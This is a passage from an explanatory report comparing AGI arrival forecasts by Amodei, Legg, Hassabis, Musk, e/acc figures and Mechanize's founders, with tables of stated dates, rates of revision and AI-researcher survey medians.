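In January 2026 Amodei wrote that stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", because other companies or authoritarian countries would carry on. By September he was calling for a slowdown, out of concern that people might lose control of AI that improves itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted his appeals with METR's finding that Anthropic had about doubled the pace at which it was improving its models.

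On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones, and that the wait could get longer. The company also delayed its next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic was facing mounting criticism from the AI-safety community, which it had once counted as its closest ally.

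A two-week wait for each model makes little difference to a forecast with a one-year range. Longer waits, or a slowdown across the industry, could push powerful AI past 2027 even if Amodei was right about the technology. In 2023 he told Patel that a deliberate slowdown was the main thing that could prevent his forecast from coming true.

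## Google DeepMind's founders and Elon Musk

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and is now its chief AGI scientist. In 2009 he was already writing about 2028 as a possible date for AGI. Hassabis's dates have varied more and refer to a harder milestone. Elon Musk has given several near-term dates, and those for 2025 have passed.

### Where Legg's 2028 comes from

| Stated | Legg's forecast for human-level AI or AGI |
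|---|---|
| About 2000 to 2009 | 2025 |
| December 2009 | Most likely year 2025, mean 2028, 90% chance of falling between 2018 and 2036 |
| 2011, interview | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| December 2011 | Most likely year 2025, mean 2028 |
| October 2023 | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | 50% by 2028, for "minimal AGI" |
| September 2026 | 50% by 2028, for "minimal AGI" |
| November 2026 | Over 50%, provisionally 65%, before 2028, for "minimal AGI" |

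In October 2023, Patel asked Legg in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* how he had arrived at the date so early. Legg said he formed his view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which persuaded him that computing power and the world's data would both grow exponentially for decades. He expected this growth to increase the reward for finding algorithms that could use both at scale, so somebody would find them. Better algorithms would then make computing power and data more valuable and attract more investment.

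The trends suggested that in the 2020s a model could start to train on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. Legg thought this would eventually make AGI possible, and in 2023 he said AI had just reached that stage. His argument supports a decade rather than a particular year, because it doesn't establish how much research would still be needed. But large models trained on huge amounts of data did drive progress in the 2020s, which few people expected in 2001.

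In a blog post of 7 December 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 (they did in 2022), so he thought the main obstacle would be algorithms. He was encouraged that neuroscientists told him they already had a good idea of how the brain learns from rewards, and that machine-learning researchers were using similar methods. The cortex, which handles much of perception and thought, was harder to understand, but he guessed that within ten years artificial neural networks would be good enough to take its place in an AGI.

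A commenter, Carl Shulman, asked how Legg could be 90% sure of an 18-year window when people with similar knowledge disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends gave roughly similar dates, but admitted this was quite likely selection bias. When told that the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum disagreed very strongly, Legg wrote that he hoped Tenenbaum was right.

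### What it means to keep the same date

The 2028 in Legg's 2009 post is a mean, not a date with even odds. The even odds come from a 2011 interview, which TIME mentions in its profile of him. In December 2011 he also described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long tail of late dates. If m is the median wait and σ measures the spread, then

most likely wait = m × e^(−σ²), and mean wait = m × e^(σ²/2)

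Counting from the end of 2011, his most likely date was 13 years away and his mean was 16, which gives a median of about 15 years, or roughly the end of 2026. The curve also gives a 90% chance of AGI by about 2036, compared with 2050 in the earlier interview, a much larger change than in his central date.

Although Legg kept the same odds on the same date for 15 years, he became more confident about the next few years, presumably because AI was progressing so well. On the 2011 curve, almost half of the probability fell before September 2026. AGI had not arrived by then, so a forecaster who had learned nothing else would have cut the chance of its arriving by the end of 2028 to about 30%, but Legg still gave 50%.

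### What "minimal" AGI requires

Legg defined his milestone, minimal AGI, in the December 2025 Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. It is an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. It doesn't have to match Einstein or Mozart, because most people can't either. He had given Patel almost the same definition of AGI two years earlier, without the word "minimal".

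He would test a system in two stages:

- **Standard tasks.** The system attempts a collection of perhaps thousands of cognitive tasks on which researchers know how well people typically do. A single failure is enough to disqualify it.
- **A search for weaknesses.** A team spends a month or two looking for anything else that people can typically do and the system can't. The team may look inside the system. If it finds nothing, Legg would accept the system as AGI for most practical purposes.

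"Minimal" describes the level of skill required, but a system that outperforms every mathematician would still fail the test if it couldn't do some ordinary task. In the podcast, Legg said that AI was poor at learning new skills over an extended period, as people do in a new job, and at reasoning about pictures. Shown a red car and a blue car, for example, it might judge the blue one to be smaller when it was only further away.

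TED-AI is a much higher bar overall, although it could in principle tolerate an odd gap that Legg's test would not.

In the podcast, Legg guessed that minimal AGI was about two years away, though it could be one or five. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, "full AGI" would follow three to six years later and cover everything human minds can do, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Adding three to six years to his two-year guess puts full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033.

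### Whether Legg's forecast has come true

His forecast of even odds on AGI by 2028 is still open, but his older forecast of 2025 has passed without AGI arriving by his own definition. In December 2025 he said AI was "not there yet".

In 2009 Legg joked that sceptics would deny human-level AGI had arrived when it did. By September 2026 he was himself disputing claims that it had. Both Brockman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said AGI had arrived after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legg told the Financial Times it was too early to say so. He also doubted that Astra met OpenAI's own definition, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on the same interview. He repeated his estimate of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028.

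Ten weeks later, on 25 November, he raised the chance to over 50%, with a provisional figure of 65%. This time he said "before 2028", meaning by the end of 2027. His earlier "by 2028" could have meant either that or by the end of 2028. If he meant the end of 2028, he both raised the odds and brought the date forward by a year.

In December 2011 he also predicted a smaller milestone that was due much earlier, an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. This system would have learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language, and could solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 AI had versions of these skills, but apparently nobody had combined them. DeepMind's Gato, a 2022 model that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm, came close, though it didn't process sound. He was right about the kind of system but at least two years too early.

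Legg told Patel that if AGI had not arrived by 2028, somebody was bound to say in 2029 that he had been wrong, and that he would reply, "I said 50% chance." That is a reasonable defence of a single forecast. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if AGI took longer, since research often runs into unexpected problems. But when Patel asked for the most likely cause of a delay, Legg couldn't name one.

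### Hassabis's shorter waits

Hassabis, now DeepMind's chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, usually gives his AGI forecast as a range of years from the day he is speaking.

| Stated | Stated wait for AGI | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | "Just a few years", perhaps within a decade | By May 2033 |
| January 2025 | Three to five years | January 2028 to January 2030 |
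| Later in 2025 | Five to ten years, or about 2030 | 2030 to 2035 |
| Early 2026 | Three to five years | 2029 to 2031 |
| May 2026 | Four years or sooner | By May 2030 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

In 2023 Hassabis said AGI could be, at the short end of his estimate, "just a few years" away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). In autumn 2024 he spoke of ten years, but by January 2025 he had told Big Technology, a technology newsletter, that AGI was "probably three to five years away". In May 2026 he put the wait at four years or less because he was increasingly confident that the industry had found the right technical approach, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

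Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* quotes him from a Wall Street Journal profile as saying in October 2026, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." His predicted wait did get shorter, mostly because 21 months had passed since January 2025, but the quote describes his predicted dates much less well. Over that period, the early end of his range moved nine months later, from January 2028 to October 2028, and the late end moved three months earlier.

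However, his October 2026 range is much earlier than the five to ten years he gave later in 2025. It is hard to say which comparison is fairer, because his remarks from the same period don't agree. Kanchwala notes that other outlets reported longer waits in early 2026 than the three to five years in the profile. His forecasts have moved earlier since 2023, but not steadily.

None of these forecasts had a firm deadline before December 2026. The loosest, "just a few years", was three and a half years old by then, and AGI as he defines it had not arrived. The DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI that he runs with Legg and the Google executive James Manyika, said in September that AI still failed at some basic tasks. It expected developers to close those gaps soon.

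### The 1911 test

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He told Big Technology that it should perform consistently across all cognitive tasks and be able to invent its own scientific hypotheses, not just prove existing ones. He doubted, for example, that AI could have invented the board game Go, though it could play at world-champion level. He said any claim to have reached AGI in 2025 would probably be marketing.

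He has since turned this requirement into what he calls the Einstein Test. A developer would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911, then see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. By 1911, physicists had special relativity, and Einstein had realised that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. Astronomers had found a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's laws didn't explain, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. The system would have to connect these ideas and findings and conclude that gravity is the curvature of space and time.

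The test measures originality better than an exam does, because the answer is kept out of the training data. But today's models learn from far more text than survives from before 1911, so a system might fail because it had too little to learn from. Even one modern textbook included by mistake would invalidate the result. And a pass wouldn't prove that the system had the full range of human abilities, since it could be brilliant at physics and still be bad at reading diagrams.

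The test is also why AI's mathematical results in 2026 don't settle the matter for Hassabis. A person had already proposed the Riemann hypothesis, so proving it was a different task from thinking of it.

AGI as Hassabis defines it is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to minimal AGI. Legg's estimates from December 2025 put full AGI at the end of 2030 or later, while Hassabis's October 2026 range ends in October 2029. Unless Legg has since brought forward his date for full AGI, as he did for minimal AGI, Hassabis now expects the harder milestone at least a year sooner than his co-founder does.

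### Musk's moving deadlines

| Stated | Milestone | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI smarter than humans | About 2025 | Missed |
| 2022 | AGI | 2029 | Not yet due |
| 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Not yet due |

Musk's dates don't move steadily in one direction. In 2022 he said he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029. That looks like a later date than his 2020 forecast, but he could have said it and still expected AGI by 2025. In 2024 he again gave 2025, and in January 2026 he said at Davos that AGI would probably take another year or two.

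*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that checks prominent predictions, marks his end-of-2025 forecast as missed. By September 2026 it had settled only five forecasts, four of them as misses.

Musk offered no test for "smarter than any single human", so whether his forecast clearly missed depends on what the phrase means. It could mean that AI beats the best person at every kind of thinking. By that standard the forecast failed, because three weeks before the deadline Legg was still listing ordinary tasks that AI got wrong. It could also mean that no one person matches AI across all subjects. AI may have met that standard by 2025, when it spoke about 150 languages and reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. But in 2024 Musk had equated AGI with AI smarter than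 the smartest human, which fits the stricter meaning better, and he would hardly have needed a new date in 2026 if he thought AI had already succeeded.

Musk's January 2026 forecast will probably miss its earlier deadline too. In September Legg still thought that AI fell short of a typical person in some respects, and Musk's milestone is far above that level. Legg's 65% estimate for the end of 2027, Musk's outer limit, covers only AI that can do what most people can.

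## Effective accelerationists and allied investors

Guillaume Verdon, the best-known founder of effective accelerationism (e/acc), does not appear to have named a year for AGI since the movement began in 2022. Investors close to the movement have said AGI is already here. The founders of the start-up Mechanize, who want to automate all work, have given much later dates than most risk forecasters.

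| Stated | Speaker | Milestone | Arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Verdon and "bayeslord" | "Technocapital singularity" | None |
| November 2023 | Ege Erdil, later of Mechanize | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs | 2063 (median) |
| December 2023 | Verdon | AGI, a term he dislikes | None |
| August 2025 | David Sacks | AGI | None, but he rejected a rapid take-off |
| January 2026 | Two Sequoia Capital partners | AI that can "figure things out" | 2026 |
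| March 2026 | Vitalik Buterin | AGI | Would prefer about 2034 to about 2030 |
| May 2026 | Marc Andreessen | AGI | About February 2026 |
| July 2026 | Verdon | AGI | None |
| November 2026 | Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |

### The founding posts

Verdon introduced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. He had met the other founders in live audio chats on the site, and they came together over a shared opponent rather than a shared forecast. In one such chat a year later, recorded in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he recalled that they had bonded over their dislike of AI safety and of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good possible and has funded much AI-safety work.

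In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (10 July 2022), Jezos and bayeslord set out the theory behind the movement. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture and use more, and they treat life, evolution and intelligence as examples of this process. They describe companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence because it directs resources to the useful ones. They conclude that people should speed up this process and not try to steer it from above.

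Jezos and bayeslord call the end of this process the "technocapital singularity" and describe it as an "asymptotic limit". Taken literally, this means the singularity has no date, because a quantity approaches an asymptotic limit without reaching it. They may not have meant the term in its strict mathematical sense, though, since they also want to hasten the singularity's "advent", as if it were an event.

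Another founding post lists four goals, none with a deadline: the creation of AGI, more energy, a larger population and economy, and travel to other planets and stars. The podcaster Lex Fridman read out the list when he interviewed Verdon in December 2023.

### Why the theory gives no arrival year

To forecast a date, a person needs a scale, today's position on it, a target and a speed. The founders discuss only the speed. They rely on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they state as

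rate of increase in average fitness ∝ variance in fitness

A population improves faster when its members differ more in fitness. By analogy, an economy should progress faster when people try many different things, and regulators who narrow the range will slow it down. Even if the analogy holds, it is only about how to speed up progress and can't be used to work out how far AI has come or how far it has to go.

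The movement's one scale with clear targets is the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. A Type I civilisation uses as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Fridman asks when the movement wants to climb the scale, and Verdon explains the levels without giving a year. Sunlight delivers about 170,000 trillion watts and people use roughly 20 trillion, so reaching Type I requires an 8,500-fold increase, which would take more than 450 years at 2% growth a year. Verdon expects AI to shorten that time, but AGI is still an early step on a scale this long.

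He also told Fridman that he didn't expect a "hyperbolic singularity" and thought progress was "just one big exponential". The two curves are

exponential: x(t) = x₀e^(rt), and hyperbolic: x(t) = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

where x₀ is the starting level and r and k set the speed. The exponential is finite at every date. The hyperbola becomes infinite when t = 1/(kx₀), so anyone who believes in it can put the singularity on a calendar. The accelerating curve in the first *AI 2027* model had the same property. On Verdon's curve there is no such moment.

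But an exponential curve passes every finite level at a date that can be calculated from its growth rate, as with METR's time-horizon trend. Verdon's choice of curve therefore rules out a date for an infinite singularity, but not for AGI. To reject an AGI date as well, he needs a reason to think that human-level ability is the wrong target.

### Verdon's objection to "AGI"

In the same interview, Verdon said he disliked the term AGI because it was "very anthropocentric" to call human-level AI "general". He had spent his career on quantum computers, which can represent physical systems that neither a brain nor an ordinary computer can represent efficiently. He thought human intelligence was one point in a very large space of possible intelligences, and compared realising this to discovering that the Earth is not at the centre of the solar system.

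In July 2026 Verdon made the point with an image from black-hole physics on Manifold, the physicist Stephen Hsu's podcast, which is unrelated to the prediction market. Physics seems to break down at the edge of a black hole when seen from far away, but this is an effect of the distant observer's choice of coordinates, and someone falling through notices nothing special. Verdon thinks AGI is a similar "coordinate singularity", which looks like a sudden break only because people measure intelligence on a scale built around themselves. Altman had used the same image a year earlier to mean that humanity could not turn back.

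Verdon is right that intelligence has no single scale. AI proved hard theorems while it still failed at ordinary tasks, so the moment when it "reaches human level" depends on which tasks count. But milestones defined by comparison with humans can still be worth forecasting. Workers want to know when AI could do their jobs, and governments want to know when it could outwit the people in charge of it. In 2023, Erdil, Cotra and Kokotajlo forecast when AI could do 99% of remote jobs, which they could do without settling what general intelligence is.

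### What Verdon will predict

Verdon also argues against detailed forecasts in general, because small errors in what we know today grow exponentially in a chaotic system. He gave this reason when he declined to give Fridman a probability that AI would kill most people. He thought the laws of physics were the only sound basis for prediction, and that they favour systems that grow.

Like Verdon, Yudkowsky and Soares think they can predict where AI is heading but not when it will get there, and they refuse to name a date. They expect extinction, while Verdon expects growth.

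Verdon doesn't apply this caution to every technology. Half an hour later he told Fridman that he was optimistic about quantum computing on a timescale of 10 to 15 years (2033 to 2038). In July 2026 he expected AI to match the brain's energy efficiency, or at least get closer to it, within a decade "for sure". He may give timescales for these because he knows both fields well. But AI is no more chaotic than the market for quantum computers, so chaos alone doesn't explain why he gives no date for AGI.

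The closest Verdon came to an AI forecast was telling Hsu's colleague John Greer that AI may level off for a while until a new kind of computer restarts progress. He reasoned that the industry can build only so many nuclear reactors to power its chips. He admitted that he was biased, since his company, Extropic, is developing such a computer. He also dismissed the idea that human-level AI would improve itself overnight, because computation has physical limits.

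Verdon doesn't reject every restriction. In a debate with Connor Leahy, who runs an AI-safety company, he accepted that it might be right to ban some technologies, according to a viewer's notes, *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*. He also told Greer that some regulation of AI might be acceptable, but that none was best for now, until people understand how the technology works. His lack of a date for AGI weakens this argument, because nobody can tell whether there is time to wait without some idea of when AI will be powerful enough to need rules.

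### Buterin's case for eight years over four

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts much of the case for technology but wants to choose which kinds advance first. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its size, and that pursuing profit won't by itself lead in the right direction. He calls this position d/acc, for defensive or decentralised acceleration.

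On 25 March 2026, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's investment firm released a debate between Buterin and Verdon, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, on its podcast, the a16z crypto show. Buterin said he was not against AGI but thought it would be safer in eight years (2034, counted from the debate) than in four (2030), according to Coinlive, which relays another outlet's summary. He thought a four-year delay was worth having but a 400-year delay was unacceptable.

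These positions are consistent if the first few years of delay provide most of the safety, while every year of delay forfeits about the same amount of benefit. Buterin expected early gains because he thought some kinds of progress need people's involvement and can't be sped up by more computing power. He worried that AI's power could fall into the wrong hands. According to Coinlive, his greatest worry was that AI could make authoritarian rule permanent by removing the ways people once escaped it.

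Buterin was comparing two futures, not forecasting either. He gave no probability for 2030 and doubted that humanity could choose the eight-year path.

Verdon argued against delay on Manifold that July. Greer asked whether he would want China to stop if the United States paused its most advanced AI work. Verdon replied that even if the two countries agreed to pause, they would secretly continue because there was too much to gain. He also argued that a pause would need a central authority with control over every computer, and that people who seek power would end up running it. Like Buterin, he fears permanent authoritarian control, but he expects it to come from the attempt to slow AI down. He wants to spread AI widely so that no company or government gets far ahead.

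Neither argument depends on AGI being four years away. If Verdon is right that nobody would keep to a pause, a pause would fail in 2050 as well as in 2030.

### Investors who think AGI has arrived

Andreessen, an ally of the movement, joined its two founders, Verdon and bayeslord, for the Twitter discussion in March 2023. That October he published a "techno-optimist manifesto", which Buterin summarises as a call for renewed enthusiasm about technology and for using markets to build it. The manifesto gave no year for AGI, and it listed both founders' accounts among its "patron saints".

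In May 2026 Andreessen said AI had crossed the AGI threshold about three months earlier, around February. That was seven months before Brockman made a similar claim about GPT-6 Astra. Legg thought Brockman's claim was premature, so by Legg's test Andreessen's was too.

His claim is also hard to reconcile with Verdon's remarks that summer. Verdon said that some very intelligent people were still "definitely smarter" than Anthropic's Claude Mythos in many respects, and that robots didn't yet work well because AI had not mastered everyday physics. He described human-level AI as still to come. The movement's founder and its most prominent investor therefore disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived, and e/acc's principles offered no way to settle the question.

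Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, investors at Sequoia Capital who are not e/acc members, had made a similar claim in January 2026 in the essay *2026: This is AGI*. They defined AGI as the ability to figure things out, and thought that AI agents able to work through long tasks had this ability. This definition is much easier to meet than the other milestones. An agent that finds a good job candidate by trying several searches and dropping the ones that fail has figured something out, but it may be unable to do the rest of a recruiter's job.

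The definition suits investors, who need to know whether a product is useful enough to sell. Investors also gain when others believe that AI has passed a historic threshold, because the belief raises the value of companies they own. Sequoia's stake in OpenAI is a reason to check what Grady and Huang mean by AGI before comparing their date with others', though it doesn't make their claim false.

### David Sacks and the rejection of a rapid take-off

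Some supporters of fast AI development have argued that AI has advanced more slowly than the risk forecasters predicted. In August 2025 Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. He wrote that the leading models had clustered around similar scores, whereas in those narratives one leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals behind.

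Sacks's argument is about what happens after AI becomes very capable, and he gave no date for AGI. His observation would still hold if several companies reached AGI early, in the same month and with similar models. His evidence was also weak against *AI 2027*, because a close race in 2025 was compatible with a scenario in which AI doesn't take over AI research until 2027.

### Mechanize and Ege Erdil

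Mechanize is the clearest evidence that a person can favour fast automation and expect it late. Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, all formerly of Epoch AI, founded the company in 2025. It builds simulated work environments in which AI companies train and test their models, and its customers include the top labs, according to the Manifold show notes. Barnett also wrote the criteria for Metaculus's strong AGI question.

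While still at Epoch, Erdil and Barnett recorded a conversation about why their timelines differed, by a factor of two or three according to Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that Barnett thought AI that drives substantial economic growth was 10 to 15 years away, while Erdil thought it was 30 to 35 years away or more. An AI wrote the summary, and the person who posted it had not listened to the recording, but the figures match Epoch's description of the gap.

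Barnett and Erdil disagreed mainly about how many obstacles were left. Barnett thought AI had dealt with games, language and mathematical reasoning, so perhaps only one or two large problems remained, such as acting independently over long periods. Erdil expected many more, because solving one problem in AI had often exposed others that nobody had noticed. He also thought all the extra computing power that companies could foresee might be enough to solve only one more major area.

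In 2023, Erdil gave 2063 as his date for the automation of remote jobs. By 27 November 2026, his median for full automation was 2040, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Full automation is probably harder because it includes physical work, so his views have likely shifted by more than the 23 years between the two dates.

By then Erdil had left Mechanize for Google DeepMind and was debating Kokotajlo again. They disagreed most about a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself without more chips or real-world data. Better models would use the same resources more efficiently and find further improvements, producing perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance within three years because he thought the evidence didn't justify more, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

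According to Patel, Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. If such an explosion would soon lead to full automation, this figure and his 2040 median imply a probability of nearly 10 percentage points a year through 2028, then fewer than 3 points a year until 2040. The forecast is unusual because it makes the next two years the riskiest, although the median is 14 years away. Both men agreed that their probabilities were close enough for the world to need a serious plan either way.

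Erdil still thought it was too early to pause AI development. For 2027, he forecast AI that could beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that could fold laundry at roughly human speed. These forecasts will be easier to check than his median.

### Whether accelerationists need a near date

Near dates for AGI are common among accelerationists and their allies but are not part of the position. The founders argue that growth is good and that central control fails, and both claims could be true whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2060. Musk has given some of the nearest dates of anyone, and Verdon praised his plans for SpaceX as "straight up e/acc gospel". But Musk's near dates did not originate with e/acc, since he was already giving them in 2020, two years before it existed.

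An accelerationist can also have practical reasons to favour a near or a distant date. A near date helps a company raise money and hire staff, and it fits Verdon's belief in "hyperstition", the idea that expecting a future helps bring it about. A distant date helps in arguments against regulation, because it is easy to call rules premature when the technology is decades away. On Manifold, Verdon argues against regulating yet on the grounds that people don't understand the technology, not that AGI is far off. In July 2026 he blamed the risk camp for making AGI a target, saying it had described human-level AI so vividly that lab heads saw a product worth building.

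## The camps' dates compared with each other and with outside experts

In January 2026, people warning about AI gave later AGI dates than most of the people building it, but by November that was no longer true. The table shows the dates at five moments, using each person's nearest statement within about six months, or one from the same year if the month is unknown. Brackets mark dates that aren't medians. A cell is empty if there is no such statement.

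| Forecaster | Late 2020 | End of 2022 | April 2025 | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2030, point of no return | 2027, not specified | 2028, AGI | December 2030, TED-AI | 2027, Superhuman AI Researcher (likely) |
| Lifland | 2041, weakly general AI | 2050, transformative AI | 2031, TED-AI | January 2035, TED-AI | 2027, Superhuman AI Researcher (likely) |
| Cotra | 2050, transformative AI | 2040, transformative AI | | | |
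| Mowshowitz | | | 2031, AGI | | 2027, Superhuman AI Researcher (just under 50%) |
| Altman | After 2031, AI that does almost everything | By May 2033, AI beyond experts in most fields (conceivable) | By January 2029, AGI (probable) | March 2028, automated AI researcher (goal) | End of 2026, AGI (expected) |
| Amodei and Anthropic | | | Late 2026 or early 2027, powerful AI (expected) | January 2027 to January 2028, powerful AI (possible) | June 2027 to June 2028, powerful AI (likely if scaling continues) |
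| Hassabis | | By May 2033, AGI (possible) | January 2028 to January 2030, AGI (probable) | 2029 to 2031, AGI | October 2028 to October 2029, AGI |
| Legg | | | | 2028, minimal AGI | Before 2028, minimal AGI (65%) |
| Musk | About 2025, AI smarter than humans | 2029, AGI (latest) | End of 2026, superintelligence (latest) | End of 2026 or 2027, AI smarter than any human | |
| Erdil | | | 2035, all remote work (30%) | | 2040, full automation |
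| Metaculus, weak question | About 2032 | 2028 | 2026 | October 2027 | September 2027 (in July) |
| Metaculus, strong question | | 2040 | April 2030 | November 2033 | November 2030 (in July) |

The 2025 dates for Mowshowitz, Musk and Erdil come from forum user jessicata's yearly list of AI predictions. The crowd's 2022 dates come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), and its strong date for January 2026 comes from *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026). Verdon has no row because he does not appear to have named a year.

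Most cells in a column refer to different events, so the columns can't be used to rank the forecasters. The two most similar events are Amodei's powerful AI and the AI Futures Project's TED-AI. In February 2026 Amodei's 50/50 hunch was that powerful AI would arrive between early 2028 and early 2029. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was about two years later than that, and Lifland's was about six years later. By November they and their co-authors gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so their medians fall on either side of the start of that year, at or before the early end of Amodei's range.

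### How fast a date moves

The speed at which a forecaster's date moves is

rate of movement = (new date − old date) / (time between the two statements)

At a rate of zero, the date stays fixed and AGI gets a year closer every year. At a rate of one, AGI stays the same distance away, and above one it gets further away. A negative rate means the date has moved earlier.

In December 2022 Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027, taken here as mid-2027. In January 2026 it was December 2030. The median moved 3.45 years later in 3.1 years, or about 1.1 years per calendar year. It was 4.5 years away at the start of this period and 4.9 years away at the end.

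The rate is very different if measured from November 2020, when he put the point of no return at 2030. By January 2026, more than five years later, his date had moved by less than half a year, or about 0.1 years per year.

The median forecast on Metaculus's strong AGI question swings even more. Between 30 October 2025 and July 2026 it moved 2.6 years earlier, from June 2033 to November 2030, a rate of 3.5 years per calendar year. In the eight months before that, it had moved later at a rate of about 4.5 years per calendar year.

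| Forecast | Period | Movement of the date | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, transformative AI | 2020 to 2022 | 10 years earlier | −5 |
| Legg, even odds on AGI by 2028 | 2011 to September 2026 | None | 0 |
| Kokotajlo | December 2022 to January 2026 | 3.45 years later | 1.1 |
| Lifland, TED-AI | April 2025 to January 2026 | 3.5 years later | 4.5 |
| Anthropic and Amodei, powerful AI | March 2025 to June 2026 | 6–8 months later | 0.5 |
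| Hassabis, middle of his range | January 2025 to October 2026 | 3 months later | 0.1 |
| Metaculus, weak question | December 2024 to June 2026 | 1.5 years later | 1.0 |
| Metaculus, strong question | February 2025 to July 2026 | 7 months later | 0.4 |

Rates over less than a year or two mostly reflect the starting point. The rates also don't measure accuracy. Legg's is the steadiest in the table, but nobody yet knows whether his forecast is right.

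### Whether AGI is always a few years away

In late 2025 a forum post, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (EA stands for effective altruism), accused AI forecasters of repeatedly postponing their predicted dates. Its examples included *AI 2027*, whose forecast had moved later, and the Metaculus crowd, whose forecast had moved from 2030 to 2033 within the year. The post compared them with Musk, who has predicted every year since about 2018 that Teslas would drive themselves within about a year.

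The post is more careful than the slogan. According to the post, there is nothing wrong with moving a date, and it is hard to tell a sensible adjustment from the same mistake made again. Its advice is that people who keep moving their dates should rethink their assumptions from the beginning. Kokotajlo and Lifland did much of this a few weeks later, when they replaced their model.

A footnote says the crowd's date was moving three years later each year and would reach 2057 by 2033 at that rate, but it calls this kind of extrapolation ridiculous. That criticism was right, because the crowd's date was back in 2030 by the following July.

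Even a steady rate of one needn't be a mistake. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance p of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. The median wait is then the n for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1/2

If p, the yearly chance of AGI, is 13%, then n, the median wait, is five years. A forecaster who learns nothing new will say "five years" every year until AGI arrives, without making a mistake. Evidence against such a forecast builds up slowly because, if the 13% is right, there is a 50% chance of no AGI after five years and a 12.5% chance after fifteen. Read this way, Kokotajlo's December 2022 figure of 4.5 years left a 62% chance that AGI would not arrive by January 2026, so the lack of AGI by then is only weak evidence against his forecast.

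The charge fits Musk much better, because he sets deadlines. In 2025 he said superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". In January 2026 he extended the deadline to 2027. Amodei's and Hassabis's dates have slipped too, but by much less than the time that has passed.

Surveys of AI researchers show the same habit in a milder form. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared two surveys that asked AI researchers the same questions in 2016 and 2022. Over those six years, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, or half a year per year. He suspects that many researchers choose a wait that sounds reasonable, such as five to ten years for something of medium difficulty, and would choose the same wait in any year. This is related to the old joke that AGI is always 30 years away, which he calls Platt's Law after the writer Charles Platt.

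### The surveys of AI researchers

The surveys are the largest source of dates from outside the three camps. In them, researchers who have published at leading AI conferences estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also estimate when machines could perform every occupation.

| Survey | Respondents | Median for every task | Median for every occupation |
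|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | About 740 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

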